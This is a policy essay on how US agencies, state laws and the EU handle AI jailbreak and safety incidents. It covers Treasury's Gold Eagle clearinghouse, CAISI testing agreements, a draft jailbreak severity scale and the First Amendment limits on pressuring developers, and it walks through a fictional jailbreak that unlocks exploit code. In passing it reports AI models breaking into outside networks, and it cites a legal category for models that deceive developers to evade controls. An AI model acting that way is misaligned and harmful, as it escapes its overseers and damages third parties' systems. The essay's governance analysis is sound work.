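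Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. Without coordination, several companies may scan the same program and report the same bug to its maintainers.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, 12 days late on July 14. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities and relied on "existing authorities", so the launch gave officials no new power to demand reports. No company has to take part, and the order sets no deadline for reporting a flaw.

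Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists what the announcement left out, including who takes part, how long findings stay inside the group, and whether a software company may warn customers outside it. The last omission could raise a First Amendment question, because a company's silence is less clearly voluntary if officials decide when it may speak to its own customers and leaving the programme means no longer receiving the programme's warnings.

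Reporting also carries some risk. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle and also houses one of the main federal bank regulators. A company that wants immunity under the 2015 information-sharing act should check that its report goes through CISA's official channel.

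Gold Eagle is designed to handle flaws in ordinary software. Section 2(d) does not mention jailbreaks or models that have broken into a network, so a developer would need to report those incidents to someone else.

### CAISI's agreements and Anthropic's commitments

CAISI is the obvious recipient for reports of jailbreaks. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* notes that these agreements are all voluntary and that no law requires a company to submit a model.

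The agreements are mainly about testing, but they help in an emergency because CAISI's staff already know the developer's engineers and how its safeguards work. A call from them would also alarm the developer less than a call from a Commerce Department official it didn't know.

Anthropic went further on June 30, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the officials and to set aside computing power for government testing.

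For incidents, the company promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and share its fixes so that officials could test them. It also promised to join the clearinghouse and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, it would start deploying a partial fix as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

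These promises set no deadline in hours, don't define "significant" or name the agencies, and include no penalty for a breach. But Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the export controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. A late report could therefore bring back the controls on two models, and Lutnick would decide whether it was late. The vague terms mostly help him rather than the company.

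### A scale for jailbreaks

A shared measure of severity would make "significant" less vague. In July, Anthropic published a draft measure it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
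| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

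The scorer adds up the four results and converts the total to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if there is no quick repair, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would have scored 0, because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Officials could still have disputed the tests in June, but they would have had to say what the bypass let an attacker do that other tools did not, which is a much narrower question than whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic took more than two weeks to publish its comparisons with weaker models, so a score on the first night would be little more than an estimate.

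The draft has some weaknesses. A developer would often be scoring its own product. The baseline includes other companies' models, so a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a rival releases a stronger model with poor safeguards, even though attackers are then better off. The scale covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon. None of its levels triggers a call to the government.

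### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Accord had no dates until the White House published a list on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors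 to finish their work.

None of these dated commitments requires a company to tell the government about an incident. They could still uncover more incidents, because an auditor may ask to search old test records, which is how Anthropic found its own break-ins.

The Accord contains no penalty of its own, but the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken privacy policy as deception. A developer that advertised independent audits but never hired an auditor could face the same kind of case. A promise made only to officials would be harder to enforce this way, because no customer relied on it.

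### Duties to report under state, federal and European law

The two main state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table compares them with a federal rule on cyberattacks and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | The governor's emergency office within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
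| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers report similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, once a final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure companies report substantial cyberattacks on themselves, and ransom payments | CISA, within 72 hours of an attack or 24 hours of a payment | A subpoena, then enforcement in court |
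| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office without undue delay; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed computing threshold will miss a dangerous model if a developer learns to train it with fewer operations.

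All but one of the law's categories of incident require an injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anyone arguing that companies should have reported the summer's break-ins would probably start with this category.

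A developer can give the 24-hour notice to any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency, so a call to the FBI about a threatened hospital might satisfy the requirement. The emergency office may share reports with the federal government, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a state report. If the White House finishes its own reporting process, a developer might be able to make a single report for both the state and the White House.

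New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to SB 53 and moved its start to 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. That deadline suits a model incident much better than SB 53's 15 days, although a company can delay it by being slow to decide what happened.

The 2022 federal act puts the duty to report on the victim. If a model broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it. The developer would have to report only if it was a covered company and the attack also hit its own systems. This duty would have helped little in July, because the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed that Claude was inside their systems. Companies have no duty under the act until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline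 and moved its target to May 2026.

The administration has tried to limit the state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025 on overriding state AI laws. The December order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace state disclosure rules. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to report information. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so developers must keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes.

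That order is in some tension with the task force's October 2026 demand that developers disclose incidents to the federal government. If a state violates the First Amendment by requiring incident reports under a statute, a White House demand with no statute behind it can hardly be easier to defend.

### Can a law compel a company to report?

A reporting statute avoids most of the problems with jawboning. An official who asks for a report under SB 53 does not need to hint that an export licence might depend on it. Legislators debate such a statute in public, it applies to every developer above the threshold, and a company can read it before an incident and challenge it in court. Justice William Brennan's main complaint about Rhode Island's book commission was that it had escaped this kind of review.

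But the First Amendment also protects a company's choice not to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing facts, applying a test that is easy for the government to pass. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

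The Ninth Circuit declined to apply that test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that such a report reveals a company's opinions on disputed political subjects and is not advertising. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and decided that the reporting requirement would probably fail. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

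A developer could cite *X Corp.* to challenge SB 53. An incident report isn't advertising either, and it must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which takes judgement. Admitting that a model has increased the risk of catastrophe is more controversial than stating who pays court costs. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that required online businesses to report on how their products might harm children, partly because the law forced them to give opinions.

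The state has the better argument about the core of the report. The date of a break-in, the system the model entered and what it did there are facts that engineers can check, not political opinions. Governments have long required such reports, from tax returns to workplace accidents. In 1995 the Eighth Circuit rejected most of a lawyer's First Amendment objection to an Internal Revenue Service form for reporting large cash payments. SB 53's incident reports also go to an agency rather than the public, so the developer doesn't have to criticise its own product in front of customers.

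The law's other duties are more open to legal challenge. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise those assessments when they release a model. A company that thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated could argue that the state is forcing it to take a side in a public debate. A statute would be safer if it required companies to report the facts of an incident soon after it happened, and left their views about its meaning to a later, optional statement.

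### When a voluntary promise becomes a lever

A pledge raises none of these compelled-speech problems as long as the company is really free to withdraw it. It can also cover more than a statute does. California's emergency office said the OpenAI hack fell below its threshold, whereas Anthropic has promised to notify officials of any significant jailbreak, even if nobody is hurt.

The risk is that officials make something else depend on the promise. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees with those who saw an informal licence in the GPT-5.6 preview. It also argues that secret rules would let officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but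 an outsider would have no way to find out, which is a fair objection to keeping the procedure secret.

The opposing view also has merit, because if every benefit turned a pledge into coercion, the government could never contract for safety. Governments routinely reward cooperation, and a customer may choose the supplier that is more open about its faults. An agency that buys a model can sensibly require the supplier to report within hours when someone bypasses the model's safeguards.

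Congress required groups that received money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that condition for American groups because it governed what they said outside the programme as well as how they spent the money. By the same reasoning, the Department of War could require incident reports about the version of a model it uses. It would have a much weaker legal case for making a contract depend on how the developer's public chatbot answers questions, or on the company's silence about an incident.

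Approvals are more dangerous than contracts, because a developer that loses a contract can still sell to everyone else. Suppose an official tells a company that its next export licence will go more smoothly if it honours the Accord. The remark has an obvious connection to export control if the company has not kept a promise to secure the model's weights against foreign theft. If the unkept promise was to let officials see a report before publication, there is no obvious connection, and a court applying *Vullo* could treat the remark as a threat even though the company made the promise freely.

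## A procedure for urgent contact that would meet the legal tests

Officials would be less likely to make a remark like that if they had agreed on a procedure before the incident. The Fable 5 shutdown prompted several proposals. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to receive reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and rate their severity before anyone chooses a response. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends public criteria, a written CAISI finding before the Commerce Department restricts a model, and orders that expire. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) starts from the way security researchers report software flaws, telling the company in confidence and giving it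 a fixed time to repair them.

These proposals deal mainly with evidence and orders, and offer little guidance on how an official should word a request. The FBI's procedure for warning social media companies and paragraph 24 of the Missouri decree provide some of that guidance, because both let officials share facts while the company decides what to do. The decree is only a settlement, as DiResta stresses, so it doesn't prove that a court would accept the same approach in an AI case.

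### An invented incident, hour by hour

This incident and its numbers are fictional. At 6 pm on a Tuesday, a CAISI tester finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of a popular public model. In 34 of 40 attempts, the model writes exploit code, covering six unrelated kinds of software flaw. The tester has time to run only five of the exploits, and all five work. Nothing suggests that attackers know about the prompt.

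| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | CAISI saves its evidence and sends the developer a technical notice |
| 2–12 | The developer makes its own assessment |
| 12 | CAISI requests a specific change and explains why |
| 12–24 | A second technical team tests the bypass |
| 24–30 | The developer accepts, offers an alternative or refuses |
| 30–48 | CAISI tests any repair, and officials decide whether to insist |
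| 48 | If a statute allows it, a senior official signs a written order |
| 48–72 | The developer gets a hearing, and the order stands, changes or ends |

The notice goes to a security contact the developer has named in advance. In June Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, so at least one company should answer at 8 pm. CAISI includes the prompt, the transcripts and the model version, and lists what it has not checked. Similarly, the Justice Department told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that when the FBI warns a company, the report the company receives must contain the specific facts behind the warning. Anthropic at first got only verbal evidence about Fable 5 and could not easily test those claims.

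The developer's engineers then check what the prompt unlocks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only answers to those requests. This jailbreak unlocks more than that. Weaker public models can write exploits for only three of the six kinds of flaw. The developer also searches its logs for other people who have used the prompt. CAISI does not ask for their names, so a court is less likely to treat the search as a government search.

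After CAISI makes its request at hour 12, a second team repeats the tests without seeing CAISI's rating of the bypass, which was 3 on Anthropic's draft scale of 0 to 4. The second team runs all 34 exploits, finds that only 14 work, and rates the bypass 2. The scale gives a lower score for capability gain when an attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the useful answers.

Twelve hours is probably enough for this work. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Repeating a known technique should be quicker. But the institute needed days to extend a Fable 5 jailbreak from single answers to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. CNAS wants severity ratings to cover such tasks, so the rating at hour 24 would have to leave that part undecided.

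The second team should be independent of both CAISI and the developer. The NSA has the skills, but it belongs to the department that Anthropic is fighting in court, so Anthropic might not trust its opinion. The UK institute or a private laboratory could do the work instead. Anthropic says that the UK institute and private laboratories examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so they would have earlier work to build on.

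At hour 30 the developer agrees to train a new classifier. Until it is ready, only customers who have verified their identity can ask the model for exploits. The developer declines to suspend the model, with good reason, because a shutdown can also do harm. Maldonado notes that, according to British lawmakers, hospitals and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. At hour 46 CAISI confirms that the classifier works, so no order is needed.

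### Three versions of the official's message

The message at hour 2 contains only facts:

> Our testers used the attached prompt to make your public model write exploit code for six kinds of software flaw. It did so in 34 of 40 attempts. We ran five of the exploits, and all worked. We have seen no sign that attackers know the prompt, and we have not tried it on other models. Our engineers can answer questions all night.

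At hour 12 CAISI adds a request and a disclaimer:

> Please stop the model from producing working exploits in response to this prompt, by Thursday evening if you can. Hospitals run some of the affected software. You can choose the method. We are not asking you to block explanations of security flaws. This request has no legal force. You may decline, and declining will not affect your contracts, licences or access to our testers. If the government ever orders a change, the order will be separate, in writing and based on the danger.

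A worse official might send this instead:

> We need this fixed by Thursday evening. Your export licence and your contract renewal are both on our desks this month, and it would be a shame if this got in the way. We are counting on your cooperation.

The table rates how strongly each *Vullo* factor points towards coercion, assuming that CAISI sends the first two messages and a Commerce official with a say over licences sends the third.

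| Factor | Facts only | Request with a disclaimer | Request mentioning contracts and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Low | Low | High |
| Regulatory authority | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High |
| Perceived threat | Low | Moderate | High |
| Adverse consequences | Low | Low | High |

The first two would score higher on authority if the export control bureau sent them. The request scores moderately on perceived threat because a developer that remembers the Fable 5 directive may worry regardless of what the message says.

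Older cases collected in David Greene's Knight Institute essay suggest that the second message would survive a legal challenge. In 1983 the Second Circuit found no coercion in a New York official's letter that asked shops not to stock a board game and told them their cooperation "would be a genuine public service". In 2021 the Tenth Circuit reached the same result for the mayor of Colorado Springs, who had encouraged businesses to pay attention to the events they hosted but acknowledged that he had no authority to restrict speech.

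The third message clearly implies a penalty without stating one. Greene writes that courts look for economic threats where a company relies on the government's goodwill for future contracts or other benefits. The Missouri decree also forbids agencies to threaten an "economic government sanction". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026) asks whether that phrase goes somewhat beyond *Vullo*. If it does, mentioning a contract is legally a little safer than mentioning a licence, but a sensible official would not rely on the difference.

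A plaintiff would still have to show that the third message restricted protected speech. It easily could if a frightened developer responded with the broadest filter available. The second message reduces that risk by naming the capability that worries CAISI and excluding explanations from the request, and it gives a judge no reason to suspect that officials dislike an opinion.

### What a disclaimer can't promise

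In FIRE's *Government communications with social media companies can threaten First Amendment rights*, Aaron Terr compares an FBI flag to a boss asking an employee to stay late. The comparison also applies to CAISI's request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes a similar point about the White House's objection to wider Mythos access. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, but the government could then have made an already poor relationship worse.

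The best reply is to make the disclaimer true. A CAISI engineer cannot make promises for the export control bureau, but the commerce secretary supervises both and could sign a standing instruction that nobody may consider a refusal when deciding on a licence or contract. Officials could then publish how many companies had declined requests and whether any of them later lost a licence or contract, because developers would learn more from a few refusals without consequences than from any disclaimer.

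The instruction would not work if someone more senior ignored it. A commerce secretary's memo would not have stopped President Trump from cutting Anthropic off after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. But the instruction would at least give the company useful evidence in a retaliation case.

An official also cannot honestly promise that a refusal will have no effect. If the danger is serious enough and a statute applies, the government may order the repair that the company declined to make. The order must address the danger itself, and officials may not add a penalty for the refusal. The sample message mentions the possibility of an order, which makes it slightly more intimidating but also more accurate.

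### Why technical staff should make the request

Companies have less to fear from a caller who can't punish them. Pilots have reported safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences, may not use those reports to punish them unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. NASA also removes the pilots' names.

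CAISI can only partly copy this arrangement, because it shares a department with the export control bureau and because a report about a model usually identifies its developer. Technical staff would still be better placed to make the request than the two White House offices that approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6. They can explain the evidence and discuss a narrower fix, and they are less likely to have a contract dispute with the company.

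The Atlantic Council essay proposes letting the export control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. This would force the bureau to produce technical evidence, but it would also make CAISI's cooperative testing a first step towards a penalty. The essay acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

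Pipeline regulation offers a more specific protection. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, an operator facing a proposed safety order can first discuss the problem informally with the regulator. If they don't agree, the regulator must keep the operator's admissions in those talks out of the record of any later hearing. The same rule would let the AI developer speak frankly between hours 2 and 30. Officials could still rely on CAISI's own tests, because CAISI found the bypass without the company's help.

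This procedure depends on having enough testers. The Atlantic Council essay described CAISI in July as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts. If nobody at CAISI is available at night, a regulator or a political appointee will probably call the company instead.

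### One threshold for every company

In the same *Axios* report, a source familiar with the Fable 5 dispute thought that a shared way of rating jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. A published threshold would also protect companies from favouritism. If CAISI normally requests a repair at level 2, a developer that gets an urgent call at level 1 can ask why. Anthropic wants the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. As the only company to have received such an export control directive, it has an obvious interest in this, but its rivals would benefit too.

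In the hypothetical incident, the second team also tries the prompt on other public models. If the prompt works on two of them, CAISI should send their developers the same request and deadline. It should contact each developer separately to avoid helping competitors make a joint decision. The FBI also met social media companies one at a time, though it did so to have franker discussions about threats.

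Maldonado proposes that, before restricting an American model, the government show that the capability is not already available from foreign models or from models with downloadable weights. That condition is sensible for a shutdown, because shutting down a model when others offer the same capability would push users towards models that the government can't switch off. The condition is too strict for a request to repair a bypass. An attacker may prefer a hosted model because it is faster and needs no expensive hardware, so closing the bypass can help even when a determined expert has an alternative.

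### If officials insist on an order

If the second team instead confirms the higher rating and the developer refuses to change anything, officials can warn the makers and users of the vulnerable software, as CNAS also suggests. They don't need anyone's permission to do so. They do need a statute to compel the developer, and no current law clearly lets an official order a repair for domestic users. Congress would have to create that power before officials could use the last two steps in most incidents.

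Food safety law is a good model. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first give a company the chance to recall food that is probably contaminated and could cause serious illness or death. If the company doesn't act, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The FDA must offer the company an informal hearing within two days, and afterwards cancel or change the order if the grounds are inadequate. Only the FDA's commissioner may order a recall, so a junior official can't threaten one on their own authority.

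Like a safety order under the pipeline rules, the order to the AI developer should state the finding of risk, the facts behind it, the legal basis, the required action and the dates. A hazardous-cargo rule reproduced by FindLaw also limits an emergency order to what is necessary to remove the imminent danger. For this bypass, officials could require the developer to block the prompt or limit exploit-writing to verified customers. They could justify suspending the whole model only if neither measure would work.

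The developer should get a hearing within 24 hours, half the time allowed in food cases, because a hosted model starts losing customers at once and both sides already have the test results. The person who hears the case should not work for the official who signed the order. This independence is particularly important for export controls, because courts can review so little of them. If the order also blocks answers protected by the First Amendment, an internal hearing may not be enough, and officials should go to a federal judge themselves, as *Freedman* required of film censors.

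Every order should have an end date. The Atlantic Council essay recommends 30 days, with renewal only on new evidence, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have ended them sooner. Seven days would be better for a hosted model, since engineers can test a repair quickly and officials can renew the order if the repair fails. The essay also recommends that the government send its written finding to four congressional committees within 48 hours.

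The expiry should also be automatic. Under *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order to a railway lapses after 30 days if the company has requested a review that is still unfinished, unless the transport secretary declares in writing that the emergency continues. The pipeline rules have a similar 30-day limit, which starts when the regulator receives the company's petition. If nobody petitions, a pipeline order stays in force until the regulator finds that the danger has passed or a court ends it. A limit that depends on a petition would not protect an AI company that is afraid to challenge the government.

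### Keeping a record without helping attackers

CAISI should record each contact on the day it happens, including the names, the time, the requested action and the developer's response. The record discourages remarks like the one in the third message and protects careful officials from false accusations. It may also be the only evidence users have of why an answer disappeared.

Publishing the record immediately could lead attackers to the bypass, so the public version should omit the prompt and appear only after the repair. Under the U.S. Senate's JAWBONE Act, the public log would have to show the legal reason for each redaction and include the redacted text once that reason no longer applied. Inspectors general would check at least every two years whether agencies had wrongly left communications out of the log.

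Delaying publication doesn't protect a model whose weakness is permanent. CNAS considers every model fundamentally vulnerable to jailbreaks, and an attacker who reads how one prompt worked may be able to write another. Some technical details would therefore have to stay secret for years. Officials could still disclose that they had asked for a change and whether the company agreed, unless even that would reveal the weakness.

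### Whether there is time for this

Formal steps do the most harm at the start, when they delay the first notice. If a lawyer had to approve every notice, CAISI might not send one until the next morning. Lawyers can instead approve the disclaimer and layout months earlier, leaving the tester to fill in the facts. The description of the evidence should be written anew for each notice, because the inspector general's worry that FBI staff might use boilerplate to justify a warning applies here too.

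Other preparation would save hours too. CNAS proposes monthly meetings between developers, CAISI and the NSA, where engineers could get to know each other before an emergency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model. If that document described the safeguards, testers could quickly see which had failed. In food safety, the health department must have an incident command operation running within 24 hours of a serious recall, with one contact for questions from the public.

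Even a well-prepared procedure is too slow if the model is already inside a hospital's network or the prompt is spreading online. In those cases, the official should give the facts and make the request in the same call, and write the record afterwards. If a statute allows an order, the government can issue it before holding a hearing, as in food regulation. The second opinion may arrive only after the developer has acted, but it can still show whether the restriction should continue. Urgency is not a reason for the official to mention a contract or licence.
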